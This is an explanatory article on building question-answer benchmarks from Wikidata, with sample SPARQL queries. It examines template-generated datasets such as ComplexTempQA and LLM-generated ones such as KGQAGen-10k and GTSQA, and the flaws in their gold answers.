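# Generating question-answer benchmarks from Wikidata and other knowledge bases

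## What does it mean to build a test from a knowledge base?

A knowledge base stores facts about named things in a form that a program can query. Because each fact has a fixed structure, a program can also turn it into a test question and take the answer from the knowledge base. Researchers collect these questions into benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions they use to compare AI systems, including the language models behind chatbots.

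The main source of facts is Wikidata, a free knowledge base edited by volunteers and automated programs. The Wikimedia Foundation, the organisation behind Wikipedia, launched it in 2012. According to *WiDiff* (Cortés, Ehrlinger and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a tool for studying Wikidata's edit history, it had more than 120 million items in August 2025, with between 300 and 1,100 edits every minute.

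### From an entry to a question

Anything with its own entry in Wikidata is an entity: a person, a film, a country, an event. An entry consists mostly of triples, single facts written as subject, relation and object. Wikidata numbers most entities with a Q and its relations with a P, so that the same fact can appear in any language. Labra Gayo (2022), in *WShEx*, a paper on checking the form of Wikidata entries, uses part of the entry for Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web:

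| Subject | Relation | Object | Qualifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tim Berners-Lee (Q80) | instance of (P31) | human (Q5) | |
| Tim Berners-Lee | place of birth (P19) | London (Q84) | |
| Tim Berners-Lee | date of birth (P569) | 1955 | |
| Tim Berners-Lee | employer (P108) | CERN (Q42944) | start 1980, end 1980 |
| Tim Berners-Lee | employer (P108) | CERN (Q42944) | start 1984, end 1994 |
| Tim Berners-Lee | award received (P166) | Princess of Asturias Award | year 2002, together with Vinton Cerf |

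The last column holds qualifiers, which are extra data attached to a fact. Without them, the two CERN rows would be identical, and the entry wouldn't distinguish a job in 1980 from one that ended in 1994.

Most Wikidata facts have no qualifiers. Falquet and Aljalbout (2026), in *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers*, counted 1.62 billion facts on 1 January 2025 and found qualifiers on about 332 million of them, roughly 20%. Only a small part of these qualifiers are dates. About 148 million of the qualified facts record an author's position in a list of authors, and qualifiers that limit a fact to some time, place or part of its subject make up less than a tenth of all uses. A missing date is also hard to interpret. The location of the 1969 Woodstock festival has no date because it cannot change, but the Aletsch Glacier's thickness of 900 metres has no date either, even though the thickness has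 changed and may change again.

Each fact also has a rank of preferred, normal or deprecated. Normal is the default, and Berners-Lee's second period at CERN has that rank. According to Wikidata's *Help:Ranking*, editors should give the preferred rank to the most current value or the one with the widest agreement, and the deprecated rank to values known to contain errors. A value that used to be true keeps its normal rank, with start and end dates attached.

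Ranks determine which values a simple query returns. The entry for the United States lists three capitals, Washington, Philadelphia and New York, and MediaWiki's *Wikidata Query Service/User Manual* uses them to explain why each fact also has a "truthy" form, which gives only the best-ranked values. These are the values ranked preferred, or those ranked normal if none are preferred. The result therefore depends on editors marking the right value. If a city's entry lists ten mayors and nobody has marked the current one as preferred, the query returns all ten, even to a program written to handle only one.

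The language for retrieving facts from Wikidata is SPARQL. A query consists of triples with gaps in them, which the query service fills with whatever fits. This one retrieves Berners-Lee's employer in 1990:

```
SELECT ?employer WHERE {
  wd:Q80 p:P108 ?job .        # an employment of Tim Berners-Lee
  ?job ps:P108 ?employer ;    # the employer
       pq:P580 ?start ;       # its start date
       pq:P582 ?end .         # its end date
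  FILTER (YEAR(?start) <= 1990 && YEAR(?end) >= 1990)
  MINUS { ?job wikibase:rank wikibase:DeprecatedRank }
}
```

Words that start with a question mark are the gaps. The filter keeps only periods of employment that include 1990, and the last line removes facts that editors have marked as erroneous. The query returns Q42944 (CERN) from the rows in the table. The test item pairs the question "Which organisation employed Tim Berners-Lee in 1990?" with the gold answer "CERN", which is the answer the benchmark counts as right.

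That question needs one hop, which is a single step along a stored relation (here, from Berners-Lee to an employer). Longer questions need several hops. For example, "In which country is Tim Berners-Lee's birthplace?" needs two, from Berners-Lee to London and then from London to the United Kingdom, and its gold answer isn't in Berners-Lee's entry.

### Why researchers build tests this way

The method is attractive mainly because it saves labour. Once somebody has written the query above and a sentence to match, a program can replace Q80 with the number of any other person and produce a question for everyone whose employer is recorded with dates. Doing the work by hand is much slower. For *A Benchmark for Generalizable and Interpretable Temporal Question Answering over Knowledge Bases*, Neelam, Sharma and colleagues (2022) had a team of annotators write and check the SPARQL for existing questions,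 and ended with 839 questions about time.

A generated answer can also be traced to its source. The *ptc benchmark*, a set of prompts about facts that changed, stores with each prompt the identifiers of the Wikidata facts behind it. One row concerns the head of government of Ghent, where Mathias De Clercq replaced Daniël Termont in 2018. Anyone who doubts the gold answer can look up the two facts. A stored query can also be run again as the world changes. Neelam and colleagues give this as a main reason for publishing the SPARQL query with each question, since rerunning it updates the gold answers.

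The main alternative is to collect questions that people actually ask. WebQuestions, a widely used set from 2013, came from the suggestions that Google's search box offers as people type. *Fine-tuned LLMs Know More, Hallucinate Less* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which moved these questions to Wikidata, describes them as short, with little context and often only part of a name. "Lincoln" alone could mean the president, a car brand, a sparrow, an aircraft or any of several cities. Xu, Liu and colleagues also removed the year from "who does Ronaldinho play for now in 2011?" because it clashed with "now". A template, a sentence with slots that a program fills, avoids partial names because the program inserts the entity's stored name.

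Generated questions can differ from real users' questions in both difficulty and subject matter. Xu and colleagues consider synthetic and paraphrased questions easier for systems that translate questions into queries, and they cite an experiment by Campagna and colleagues in which a system scored significantly higher on paraphrases than on real users' questions. Templates can also produce awkward English. A generated test covers only what contributors recorded and the benchmark's builders chose to query. Of Wikidata's roughly 10,000 relations, Xu and colleagues judge about 3,000 useful for answering ordinary questions; the rest mostly link entries to library catalogues and other databases. Such a test may be acceptable for measuring factual recall, but it is weak evidence of how well a system would answer people's own questions.

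### A short history

Early benchmarks such as WebQuestions used Freebase, a knowledge base that Google owned. SimpleQuestions, from 2015, contains only questions that a single triple can answer, all written by people. Google announced in December 2014 that it would close Freebase. The benchmarks remained available after it closed, but their answers were not updated as the facts changed, which made them a poor match for newer language models.

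Several groups moved the old Freebase questions to Wikidata and found that a gold answer depends on how a knowledge base organizes its facts. For "When did Moscow burn?", the Freebase answer was the name of an event, the 1812 fire of Moscow. Wikidata has an entry for the fire with 1812 as its date. Neelam and colleagues could not treat the event and the date as the same answer, so annotators had to check what type of answer each question called for. Xu and colleagues converted about 60% of their questions automatically, and one member of the team converted the rest by hand.

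Other researchers wrote new questions for Wikidata from the start. LC-QuAD 2.0 (2019) used templates to produce multi-hop questions, each with its SPARQL query. CronQuestions (2021) used templates to produce questions about time. Its answers come from its own extract of Wikidata, and it has no SPARQL queries, so nobody can refresh the answers simply by rerunning stored queries. *Temporal Knowledge Graph Question Answering*, a 2024 survey by Su, Li and colleagues, lists the types of question in temporal datasets, including what came before or after an event and which event came first or last. ComplexTempQA (2024) used templates to produce more than 100 million questions.

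All of these except ComplexTempQA were meant mainly for systems that can search a knowledge base. In 2019, Fabio Petroni and colleagues published LAMA, which used the same kind of triples to test language models. It turned stored facts into sentences with a missing word, such as one about Dante's birthplace, and measured how often a model supplied the right word without looking anything up. Many later benchmarks did the same with ordinary questions instead of incomplete sentences.

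### Three uses of the same question

The same question and gold answer can be used in different tests, depending on what the system is given. If a language model receives only the question about Berners-Lee's employer and must answer from memory, the test is closed-book. Xu and colleagues give examples of wrong answers from GPT-3, a 2020 model, in this setting. When asked for the most populous country in Europe, it answered Germany instead of Russia. It also traced Melbourne's name to an invented Latin word, in the same confident tone as its correct answers. The city is actually named after Viscount Melbourne, a British politician.

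When the same model can use a search engine or a set of documents, the benchmark tests retrieval and reading. The model can then answer correctly without having memorized the fact, and a wrong answer may mean that the search missed the right page or that the model misread it.

In the oldest use, the system must query the knowledge base itself. It has to match "Tim Berners-Lee" to Q80 and "employed" to P108, then assemble a query like the one above. The system Xu and colleagues built for this answered 65% of their test questions correctly. Its mistakes look different from those a model makes when it recalls facts incorrectly. For example, when asked about the film *A Bronx Tale*, it retrieved the place of filming, but the user wanted the place where the story is set.

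Neelam and colleagues measured where such a system makes its errors. It scored 0.47 on their development questions by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a system gives wrong answers or misses right ones. The score rose to 0.60 when they supplied the correct entities and to 0.92 when they supplied the correct relations. Most of the difficulty was in matching the words of a question to Wikidata's vocabulary, which a closed-book test does not require. A closed-book score and a score for this kind of system can therefore differ widely on the same questions without contradicting each other.

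Whether an error in Wikidata makes the gold answer wrong also depends on the system being tested. A system that queries Wikidata is meant to reproduce Wikidata's answer, and Xu and colleagues assume that the stored facts are correct. A closed-book model learned from other text, so it can give the right answer and be marked wrong where Wikidata is mistaken or out of date. Researchers audit gold answers for this reason.

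### Missing facts

A knowledge base leaves out many true facts. Neelam and colleagues began with 1,271 questions that had answers in Freebase but could find answers in Wikidata for only 839, about two thirds. Xu and colleagues dropped every question about countries' trade partners because Wikidata did not record them. Even where Wikidata has a relation, entries can be missing or incomplete. Many authors have no "notable works" list, and many of the existing lists are incomplete, so for questions about an author's books, Xu and colleagues searched instead for books that name the person as author.

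The absence of a fact from a knowledge base does not show that it is false. If a person's entry lists no children, the person may have none, or no editor may have added them. Wikidata editors can mark the difference by entering "no value" or "unknown value" in place of an object. *SPARQL query service/queries/examples*, a collection of sample queries, includes one for people without children that returns only people whose entries contain an explicit "no value". A program that treated every empty field as a "no" would produce many false gold answers.

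Missing facts cause less visible errors in questions with several right answers. Berners-Lee, Vinton Cerf, Robert Kahn and Lawrence Roberts shared the 2002 Princess of Asturias Award, but Labra Gayo left out the last two to keep the example short. A question generated from that shortened entry, "With whom did Tim Berners-Lee share the award?", would have Cerf as its only gold answer, and a model that answered "Robert Kahn" would score zero despite being right. A missing fact can also make the gold answer to a counting question wrong, because it changes the total.

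Missing dates can give questions about order wrong answers that look right. One question in Neelam and colleagues' set is which team the goalkeeper Joe Hart played for before Manchester City. The query collects the teams whose end dates fall before Hart's start at Manchester City, sorts them by date and keeps the latest. If the same query runs for a player with several earlier clubs, and the most recent of them lacks an end date in Wikidata, it skips that club and returns the one before it. The wrong answer is still a plausible name in the right format, traceable to a real entry. A system that runs the same query will match it, while a closed-book model that remembers the player's career correctly will not.

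## How do templates turn stored facts into questions?

One of the simplest templates is `Who was ENTITY YEAR?`. A program fills the first slot with "Emperor of Japan" and the second with "in 1987" to produce "Who was Emperor of Japan in 1987?", and Wikidata supplies the gold answer, Hirohito. The example comes from *ComplexTempQA* (Gruber, Abdallah and colleagues, 2024), whose 100 million questions cover the years 1987 to 2023. The final version appeared in November 2025 at EMNLP, a language technology conference. The paper describes the process and the questions are public, so anyone can trace a fact from its source to the finished question and see what goes wrong.

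### Choosing events and entities

A program first needs a list of things to ask about. Gruber and colleagues made one list of events and another of other entities, such as people, films and companies. The events come from Wikipedia's year pages, each of which lists notable events of a single year. The program took every entry from 1987 to 2023.

For the other entities, Gruber and colleagues queried Wikidata with SPARQL, one kind of entity at a time. They chose the kinds, which include films and heads of state, with the help of Media Topics, a list of news subjects maintained by the press standards body IPTC. Some queries returned more entities than they wanted. The film query found over 100,000, which they cut to 35,991 using the page views of the films' Wikipedia articles, presumably by dropping the least viewed.

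The program then fills the slots and stores metadata with each question, including its type, the Wikidata numbers of the entities in the question and answer, their countries, a time span and an easy or hard label. Researchers can use this metadata to select questions about a particular year, such as 1995. DataScienceUIBK's *ComplexTempQA Dataset*, the University of Innsbruck group's download page for the data, also mentions a smaller version that stops at 2007. That version covers the same years as an archive of 1.8 million New York Times articles, which Gruber and colleagues suggest using to test systems that search for answers in old news.

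### Attributes, comparisons and counts

Gruber and colleagues sort their questions into attribute, comparison and counting questions. The table gives a template and an example of each; the last example is slightly reworded.

| Type | Template | Question | Gold answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | `When did the EVENT happen?` | When did the Fall of the Berlin wall happen? | 9 November 1989 |
| Comparison | `Did EVENT1 happen SIGNAL EVENT2?` | Did Halabja chemical attack happen after John F. Kennedy Jr.'s plane crash? | no |
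| Counting | `How often did EVENT happen TIME?` | How often did aviation accidents with more than 18 injured people happen in Spain from 1987 to 2007? | 3 |

An attribute question is about one property of one thing, such as its date, its country or its number of participants. The gold answer can still be a list. One question, about who directed the film with Bob Hoskins and John Leguizamo (*Super Mario Bros.*), has four names in its gold answer. Only Rocky Morton and Annabel Jankel are credited as directors, so a model that gives just those two names may lose marks, depending on how the benchmark scores lists. In *Towards Robust Temporal Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Tan, Ng and Bing say that earlier work on temporal reasoning had paid little attention to questions with several answers, and they built a separate benchmark around them.

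A comparison question orders two or three things by the same property, using words like "higher", "lower", "before" or "first". The answer is yes, no or the name of one of the things. Almost all of the 100 million questions are comparisons, because a list of *n* things contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. The 35,991 films alone contain about 648 million pairs, far more than the program needed.

Each pair can also yield several questions. The Innsbruck group shows the first 100 rows of the data on Hugging Face, under the name DataScienceUIBK, and six of them compare the 1994 Winter Olympics with the 2006 Eurovision Song Contest. One question is whether the Olympics had more participants, another is whether they had fewer, and a third is which event had more. The other three repeat these with the events in reverse order. All six gold answers depend on the same two participant counts, 1,737 and 37.

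### Why counting questions have thresholds

To answer a counting question, the program runs a query and counts the results. This works when the knowledge base has the complete list. Gruber and colleagues give the presidents of the United States as an example of a list they could use directly. Wikidata leaves out many minor earthquakes, however, so a count of earthquakes would be too low.

They therefore limited such questions to larger events by adding a threshold, such as a minimum number of deaths. They set it at the average for all Wikidata entries of that kind, which led to arbitrary-looking numbers such as "more than 38 deaths" and "more than 54 participants" for aviation accidents.

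A query for the Spanish question in the table could look like this:

```
SELECT (COUNT(DISTINCT ?accident) AS ?total) WHERE {
  ?accident wdt:P31 wd:Q744913 ;   # instance of: aviation accident
            wdt:P17 wd:Q29 ;       # country: Spain
            wdt:P585 ?date ;       # date
            wdt:P1339 ?injured .   # number of injured people
  FILTER (?injured > 18 && YEAR(?date) >= 1987 && YEAR(?date) <= 2007)
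}
```

The threshold probably makes the list more complete, since a crash that injured dozens of people is more likely to have an entry than a rough landing. But the query now omits any accident whose entry doesn't give the number of people injured, even a serious one that a plain list of accidents would have included.

Even rare gaps can make a count wrong. Suppose ten accidents meet the condition, and each has a 95% chance of having an entry with all the necessary data. If the gaps are independent, the program finds all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). With three accidents, it finds them all about 86% of the time. A threshold therefore helps with an incomplete list but doesn't make it complete, and the 2024 paper doesn't test how complete the lists are above the threshold.

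Many lists have no size to filter by. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *KR Completeness Tutorial Part 3* uses the linguist Noam Chomsky as an example. Wikidata gave his number of children as three but listed only one, Aviva Chomsky. For Tim Berners-Lee, it gave two and listed none. A program that counted the listed children would get one for Chomsky and zero for Berners-Lee. In these two cases, a builder could catch the error and throw out the question because Wikidata also stores the total.

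Knowledge bases often don't store a total against which to check a count. For example, Gruber and colleagues include the question "In how many years did Michael Crichton write books between 1987 and 2007?", with the gold answer 10. This matches the ten novels Crichton published in that period, each in a different year, but including his 1988 memoir, *Travels*, would make the answer 11.

### A two-hop question, step by step

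To make questions harder, Gruber and colleagues combine up to two attributes in a row. Their main example is about the height, in metres, of the highest point of the country where the 1988 Summer Olympics took place. It comes with this metadata:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Entity in question | 8470 | 1988 Summer Olympics |
| Country in question | 884 | South Korea |
| Hop property | 17, 610 | country, highest point |
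| Answer | 1950 | height in metres |
| Rating | 1 | hard |
| Is unnamed | 0 | the question names the event |
| Time span | 17 September to 2 October 1988 | dates of the Games |

The first hop follows P17 (country) from the Games to South Korea. The second follows P610 (highest point) from South Korea to Hallasan, a volcano on the island of Jeju. In SPARQL, the whole chain could look like this:

```
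SELECT ?height WHERE {
  wd:Q8470 wdt:P17 ?country .      # 1988 Summer Olympics: country
  ?country wdt:P610 ?mountain .    # that country's highest point
  ?mountain wdt:P2044 ?height .    # elevation above sea level
}
```

The third line is necessary because Wikidata's value for "highest point" is a mountain, not a number. The metadata lists only P17 and P610, so the program must have taken the 1,950 metres from somewhere else. It could have used the mountain's own entry, as this query does, or a qualifier on the highest-point fact. If it used the mountain's entry, the question strictly needs three hops.

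Each hop is another point where the stored data can make a question unreliable. Many reference works give Hallasan's height as 1,947 metres, so a model could find the right country and mountain and still not match the gold answer. The first hop can also fail. The DataScienceUIBK preview lists only the Netherlands as the country for the 2000 European football championship, although Belgium co-hosted it. A highest-point question built from that record would have the Dutch answer as its only correct one.

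### Is it a question about time?

Gruber and colleagues describe all their questions as temporal and attach a time span to each one. In the Olympics question, though, the year is only part of the event's name. Replacing "the 1988 Summer Olympics" with "the Seoul Olympics" leaves the same question without a date. A solver doesn't have to put anything in order or work out a duration, and doesn't need to know what was true at a particular moment, because South Korea's highest mountain was the same in 1988 as it is now.

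The question is "temporal" only in a weak sense, because it is a geography question that starts from a dated event. Answering it does take some knowledge of when things happened, since a model has to use the year of the Olympic Games to identify South Korea as the host.

Other researchers' categories are narrower. Those on the Max Planck Institute for Informatics page for its question-answering system EXAQT include questions about order, such as Julie Andrews's first film, and questions whose answer is a date, such as when James Cagney's spouse was born. The Olympics question fits neither group. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Temporal Dimensions in Natural Language Queries* (Lauriola, 2026) has a separate category for "atemporal" queries, and the Olympics question is atemporal in the ordinary sense of the word. Lauriola finds that atemporal queries dominate MS MARCO, a well-known collection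 of search queries.

Some questions depend on time. To answer "Who was president of the country that hosted the 1988 Summer Olympics when the Games opened?", a program needs the start and end dates of each presidency to find Roh Tae-woo. Questions like this are harder to generate in bulk. TempBench, a benchmark on Hugging Face, requires every hop in a question to hold in the same year. It has 4,000 two-hop questions but only 710 with three or more hops, because Wikidata typically has no more than three dated facts per year around a given entity.

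Gruber and colleagues also give "What was the gender of Elton John?" as an example of a question made from a template. Questions about entities get a time span that runs from birth or creation to death or destruction, so this one has a time span even though answering it requires no knowledge of dates. A researcher who wants to test knowledge of time therefore can't rely on the presence of a time span and has to choose question types whose answers depend on dates.

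### Events without names

The benchmark also contains "unnamed" events, which the program describes by their kind, year and one stored property instead of by name. Lauda Air Flight 004, for example, becomes "the aviation accident in 1991 which resulted in 223 deaths". A second query checks that nothing else in Wikidata fits the description. The program describes films in a similar way, so *La Bamba* becomes the movie with the actors Lou Diamond Phillips and Esai Morales.

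The solver is meant to identify the event from its description and then answer the question about it. The first 100 rows in the preview from DataScienceUIBK all compare unnamed events. They aren't a random sample, and 64 of them involve the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center in New York, but they do show what descriptions written by a program look like.

Some descriptions would be hard to recognize even for someone who knows the event well, because the program uses whatever type Wikidata assigns to it. The 2006 football World Cup becomes a "sports season in 2006 in Germany which had 32 participants". United Airlines Flight 93, which crashed after being hijacked on 11 September 2001, becomes an "aviation accident in 2001" with 44 deaths. That total includes the four hijackers, which could further confuse someone who remembers 40 victims. Four rows refer to a "Wikimedia list article in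 2006 which resulted in 205 deaths", dated 23 November 2006, the day of the bombings in Baghdad's Sadr City.

A wrong number in Wikidata can also make an event unrecognizable. The preview describes the 1999 Champions League final as having 1,500 spectators, but about 90,000 people watched it in the stadium in Barcelona. A football fan who knows this will look for a different match, and a model that gets the question wrong may still know about the final.

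Other descriptions give the answer away. One row compares "the car bombing in 1993 resulted in 6 deaths" with "the train wreck in 1989 resulted in 645 deaths", and the question is which killed more people. A solver can see that 645 is more than 6 without identifying either event. In 61 of the 100 rows, the question contains both of the numbers being compared. The benchmark labels all of these rows as hard. A builder could avoid the problem by never describing an event with the property under comparison, for example by mentioning deaths only when the question is about injuries.

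In one of those 61 rows, the gold answer contradicts the question. The question compares a war in 2006 that "resulted in 165 deaths" with a mass murder in 2004 that resulted in 193, and the gold answer says the war killed more people. The war's date matches the 2006 conflict between Israel and Hezbollah, in which about 165 Israelis and more than a thousand Lebanese died. The program probably found more than one death toll for the war in Wikidata and used one in the description and another in the comparison. A model that compares the printed numbers is marked wrong.

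### Broken grammar

The wording is also ungrammatical. All 100 rows have the form "Did ... had", as in "Did the car bombing ... had a higher number of death". The templates listed in the paper by Gruber and colleagues have other mistakes, including "the the movie" and "How many times won Andrea Arnold". The program makes these errors because it joins fixed pieces of text without adjusting the verb or checking whether the inserted phrase already has an article.

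Templates often produce ungrammatical questions. Kosten, Cudré-Mauroux and Stockinger (2023) note in *Spider4SPARQL* that most benchmarks for querying knowledge bases start from patterns for the SPARQL query, then get the English from crowdworkers, paraphrasing rules or templates. In the approach that Banerjee (2023) describes, a program first writes a question that is ungrammatical but has the right meaning, and crowdworkers then rewrite it in natural English. Datasets made this way are small; GraphQuestions, for example, has 5,166 questions.

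Rewriting ComplexTempQA's 100 million questions by hand, at one minute each, would take one person working 2,000 hours a year more than 800 years. Correcting the templates would take far less work because there are so few of them, and it would remove errors like "Did ... had" from millions of questions at once.

Readers seem to understand the wording. Gruber and colleagues asked 11 volunteers to rate 450 questions on a scale from 1 to 5, and they gave high marks for readability and clarity. The volunteers found some of the counting and comparison questions less clear, and Gruber and colleagues suggest rewording those in future versions. The average rating is a poor guide to a typical question, because the 450 questions were spread evenly over the question types, while comparisons make up more than 99% of the dataset.

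Bad grammar also makes a wrong answer harder to interpret. The model may lack the fact or may have misread the question. Results from a single template can't show which, but a builder could rewrite a few hundred questions in correct English and compare the scores.

### Questions that nobody would ask

A program can fill a slot with anything of the right type, even if the result makes no sense. One question in the paper starts with "Comparing country" and continues "has the company Meta Platforms a lower highest point than the company Renault?" The solver has to find each company's country, then that country's highest mountain, and compare Denali in Alaska with Mont Blanc. Another question does the same with Google and Yandex. These questions may be acceptable as exercises in following a chain of facts, but they don't resemble anything a user would want to know, and neither has anything to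 do with time.

Sometimes the comparison itself is meaningless. The preview rows compare the number of participants in the Winter Olympics, the football World Cup and the Eurovision Song Contest, all stored under the same Wikidata relation. The 1,737 participants in the 1994 Olympics are athletes, while the World Cup's 32 are national teams and Eurovision's 37 are countries. The World Cup has more than 700 players, so it is much closer in size to the Winter Olympics than those figures suggest. The gold answer happens to be right in this case, but the program can't detect that it is comparing people with teams.

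### Constraints that do nothing

Some questions contain conditions that don't affect the answer. Gruber and colleagues restrict several questions about actors to films longer than 60 minutes, including one about the years in which Quentin Tarantino acted with George Clooney. Nearly every feature film is longer than that, so the condition rarely excludes anything. In another question, the solver must count the years between 1987 and 2007 in which Birgenair, a Turkish airline, had an accident with more than 54 participants. The gold answer is 1. The airline is known for a single crash, in 1996, so the solver can ignore both the threshold and the period.

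The same can happen with "first". Suppose a template produces a question about the first award Tim Berners-Lee received, using the extract from his Wikidata entry at the start of the previous section. The extract has only one award, from 2002, so a system can ignore "first" and still give the gold answer, which means the question doesn't test whether it can put events in order. The gold answer may also be wrong, because the only recorded award need not be the person's first. Berners-Lee had won others before 2002.

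Conditions that don't change the answer make a question longer and seem more complex without making it harder. A builder can find them automatically by running the query with and without the condition. If the results are the same, the builder can drop the condition or choose another entity, such as someone with five dated awards. This check can't account for awards missing from Wikidata, but it does ensure that the condition affects the answer based on the stored facts.

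### Narrow wording

The paper includes about 35 templates. If these are most of those Gruber and colleagues used, each accounts for nearly three million questions on average. The templates have only a few fixed forms for asking about the order of two events, while a person might ask in many ways, such as "Was Halabja before or after the Kennedy crash?", "Had the Gulf War already started when Hurricane Hugo hit?" or "Which came earlier?"

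As a result, the 100 million questions aren't independent pieces of evidence. If a model misinterprets `Did EVENT1 happen SIGNAL EVENT2?`, it can fail on every question with that form, even if it can recall the dates. Conversely, a model trained on part of the dataset can learn what each template requires and do well on the rest, without being able to answer the same questions in a user's words. Adding more wordings helps with both problems, unlike adding more entities, but somebody has to write and check the new wordings.

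### What the sources select

Gruber and colleagues also examined which topics their questions cover. Aviation accidents are the most common kind of event, because Wikipedia's year pages list so many of them. Wars, natural disasters and other crises come next, so most of the events are negative. Most took place in the United States or other English-speaking countries, which Gruber and colleagues attribute to their use of the English Wikipedia. Films and people are the most common of the other entities.

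The IPTC list of news subjects helped Gruber and colleagues choose many kinds of entity, but it didn't set how many of each to include, so it doesn't guarantee broad coverage as they suggest. Those numbers depend on how many entries Wikidata has for each kind and how many remain after the cut by page views. Comparison questions enlarge the differences, because when a program pairs films with films and heads of state with heads of state, a group with ten times as many members produces about a hundred times as many pairs.

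An overall score on these questions therefore depends heavily on whether a model knows about film releases and plane crashes, and much less on whether it knows about, for example, changes in tax law or the history of a company, even though those also have dates. The metadata includes the countries and each entity's Wikidata number, which a researcher can use to look up its topic. Drawing equal samples from each country and topic would partly correct the imbalance, but it can't add events that the English year pages left out.

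## What changes when a language model writes the questions?

A language model can word every question separately, so a benchmark no longer depends on a few dozen templates. But it can also write a fluent question about something that isn't true. For several recent benchmarks, the model therefore writes from a small set of stored facts, and its output is checked before it is kept.

### From a seed entity to a checked question

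Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, describe one such system, KGQAGen, in which the OpenAI model GPT-4.1 writes questions from Wikidata facts. It works in five steps:

1. The program picks a seed entity from Wikipedia's Vital Articles, a list of the subjects that Wikipedia's editors consider most important. One seed is the Nobel Prize.
2. It samples about 15 entities that are one hop from the seed, along with the facts that connect them. For the Nobel Prize, these include the Nobel Peace Prize, Alfred Nobel and Norway.
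3. GPT-4.1 judges whether these facts are enough for a clear question with at least two hops. If they aren't, it names the entities to explore next, and the program adds 10 to 15 neighbours of each. The instructions favour specific entities, so Alfred Nobel comes before Norway. This step repeats until the facts suffice.
4. GPT-4.1 writes the question, the answer and a SPARQL query, and lists the stored facts that support the answer.
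5. The program runs the query on Wikidata and compares the result with the model's answer. If they don't match, a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, gets up to three attempts to correct the query. If these fail, the program drops the question.

The third step limits the number of facts, because a program that followed every link from a well-connected entity would collect thousands within a few hops, most of them irrelevant.

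Zhang and colleagues got 15,451 questions from 16,000 seeds. The last step removed about 30% of them, leaving 10,787 in the published benchmark, KGQAGen-10k. The Vital Articles cover a wide range of subjects, but 42% of the questions are about the arts and 17% are about astronomy.

The instructions to GPT-4.1 include a worked example about Johann Martin Schleyer, the German priest who invented the language Volapük. The sample question is which nominee for the Nobel Peace Prize founded the International Volapük Academy. A query for it could look like this:

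```
SELECT ?person WHERE {
  ?person wdt:P1411 wd:Q35637 .     # nominated for: Nobel Peace Prize
  wd:Q3358168 wdt:P112 ?person .    # International Volapük Academy: founded by
}
```

The question passes if the query returns Schleyer. But the supplied facts give the academy only one founder, so the Nobel Prize condition is redundant, as are conditions in some of the template questions.

### What the query check misses

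Running the query catches answers that the stored facts don't support. Dynamic-KGQA, another benchmark from 2025, has no such check, and its builders had a language model judge the questions instead (Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus, 2025, *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs*). One question is which actor in *The Hospital* was born in the same country as Albert Einstein, and the gold answer is George C. Scott, an American. A query with both conditions would not have returned him. Zhang and colleagues judged 45% of a small Dynamic-KGQA sample correct, against 96% of a sample from their own benchmark. The two benchmarks use different knowledge bases, so the query check may not explain the whole gap.

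The check can't catch a false fact in Wikidata, because GPT-4.1 writes from the same facts that the query later retrieves. One question is about a company that makes a product for measuring flow, but the stored "product" is flow measurement, which is a task. The check also lets missing names through. Because one entity has no English name in Wikidata, the gold answer to another question is "Q9397141", which no model would give.

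The program also does not compare the query with the English question, so the query's result can match the proposed answer even if the question has a condition that the query lacks. The table gives shortened versions of five of the 11 faulty questions that Zhang and colleagues found when they checked 300 by hand.

| Question | Gold answer | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Which owner of the Shroud of Turin is a dynasty? | Geoffroi de Charny, House of Savoy, Jeanne de Vergy, pope | Only the House of Savoy is a dynasty |
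| Which spouse of Chen Yuanyuan led the Revolt of the Three Feudatories? | Kangxi Emperor, Kingdom of Tungning, Qing dynasty, Wu Sangui, Zheng Jing | Only Wu Sangui fits |
| Which artist created a work about the transit of Mercury? | *Mercury Passing Before the Sun* | This is the painting; the artist is Giacomo Balla |
| Which architect of Costa Rica's national stadium won several elections? | Ricardo Jiménez Oreamuno | He was a politician, not an architect |
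| Which kind of "city or town" means the same as the English word "city"? | city | The question contains the answer |

A model can get credit for wrongly answering "Geoffroi de Charny" to the first question, and it gets none for correctly naming Balla in the third. Zhang and colleagues attribute six of the 11 faults, or 2% of the sample, to relations that GPT-4.1 invented. The cause isn't always clear, because a false entry for the stadium's architect in Wikidata would have produced the same question about Jiménez.

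The long lists of wrong answers suggest that the check was looser than it sounds. Zhang and colleagues first describe it as requiring two identical sets of answers, but they write in their error analysis that a single shared answer was enough. The repair step may add to the problem, because its instructions discourage GPT-4o-mini from using filters. A query that loses a condition returns more results, usually including the original answer. This may be how the Shroud of Turin question ended up with every owner in its gold answer.

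Cattaneo and colleagues found two further faults in the KGQAGen-10k test set. In one, the answer appears word for word in the question. This affects 9.4% of the questions, compared with two of the 300 in Zhang and colleagues' sample. People checking facts may approve such a question because it is factually correct, but a simple text search finds every case.

The other fault is that the seed is itself a gold answer in 70.8% of the test questions. This doesn't help a model that answers from memory, but Zhang and colleagues also tested systems that search Wikidata starting from the seed. Most of these searches began at an answer, so the scores are a poor measure of how well the systems search.

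### Known supporting facts

Cattaneo and colleagues at the chip company Graphcore built their own benchmark, GTSQA. Its 32,099 questions also come from Wikidata and GPT-4.1. Their program samples a connected set of facts, typically 20 to 100, and specifies exactly how many the model must use, up to six. The model returns a question, an answer, a SPARQL query, and lists of the facts it used and the entities it named.

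The program drops the question if the query doesn't return the answer or doesn't use every listed fact and entity. It doesn't attempt repairs, and only about 10–25% of the questions make it into the benchmark.

Running the query can also add correct answers that the model missed to the gold answer. For example, one question is who directed the Italian film, originally in French, based on Alexandre Dumas's novel *The Vicomte of Bragelonne*. GPT-4.1 proposed Fernando Cerchio, but the query found a second matching film, directed by Henri Decoin, so the stored answers include both directors.

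A researcher can use the supporting facts to tell whether a system reached an answer for the right reason. For example, one question is about the canonization status of Gregory the Illuminator's grandchild, and the answer is "saint". Gregory was a saint too, so a system that looks up Gregory and ignores the grandchild also gets the question right. The researcher can see this mistake in the list of retrieved facts, but not in the final answer.

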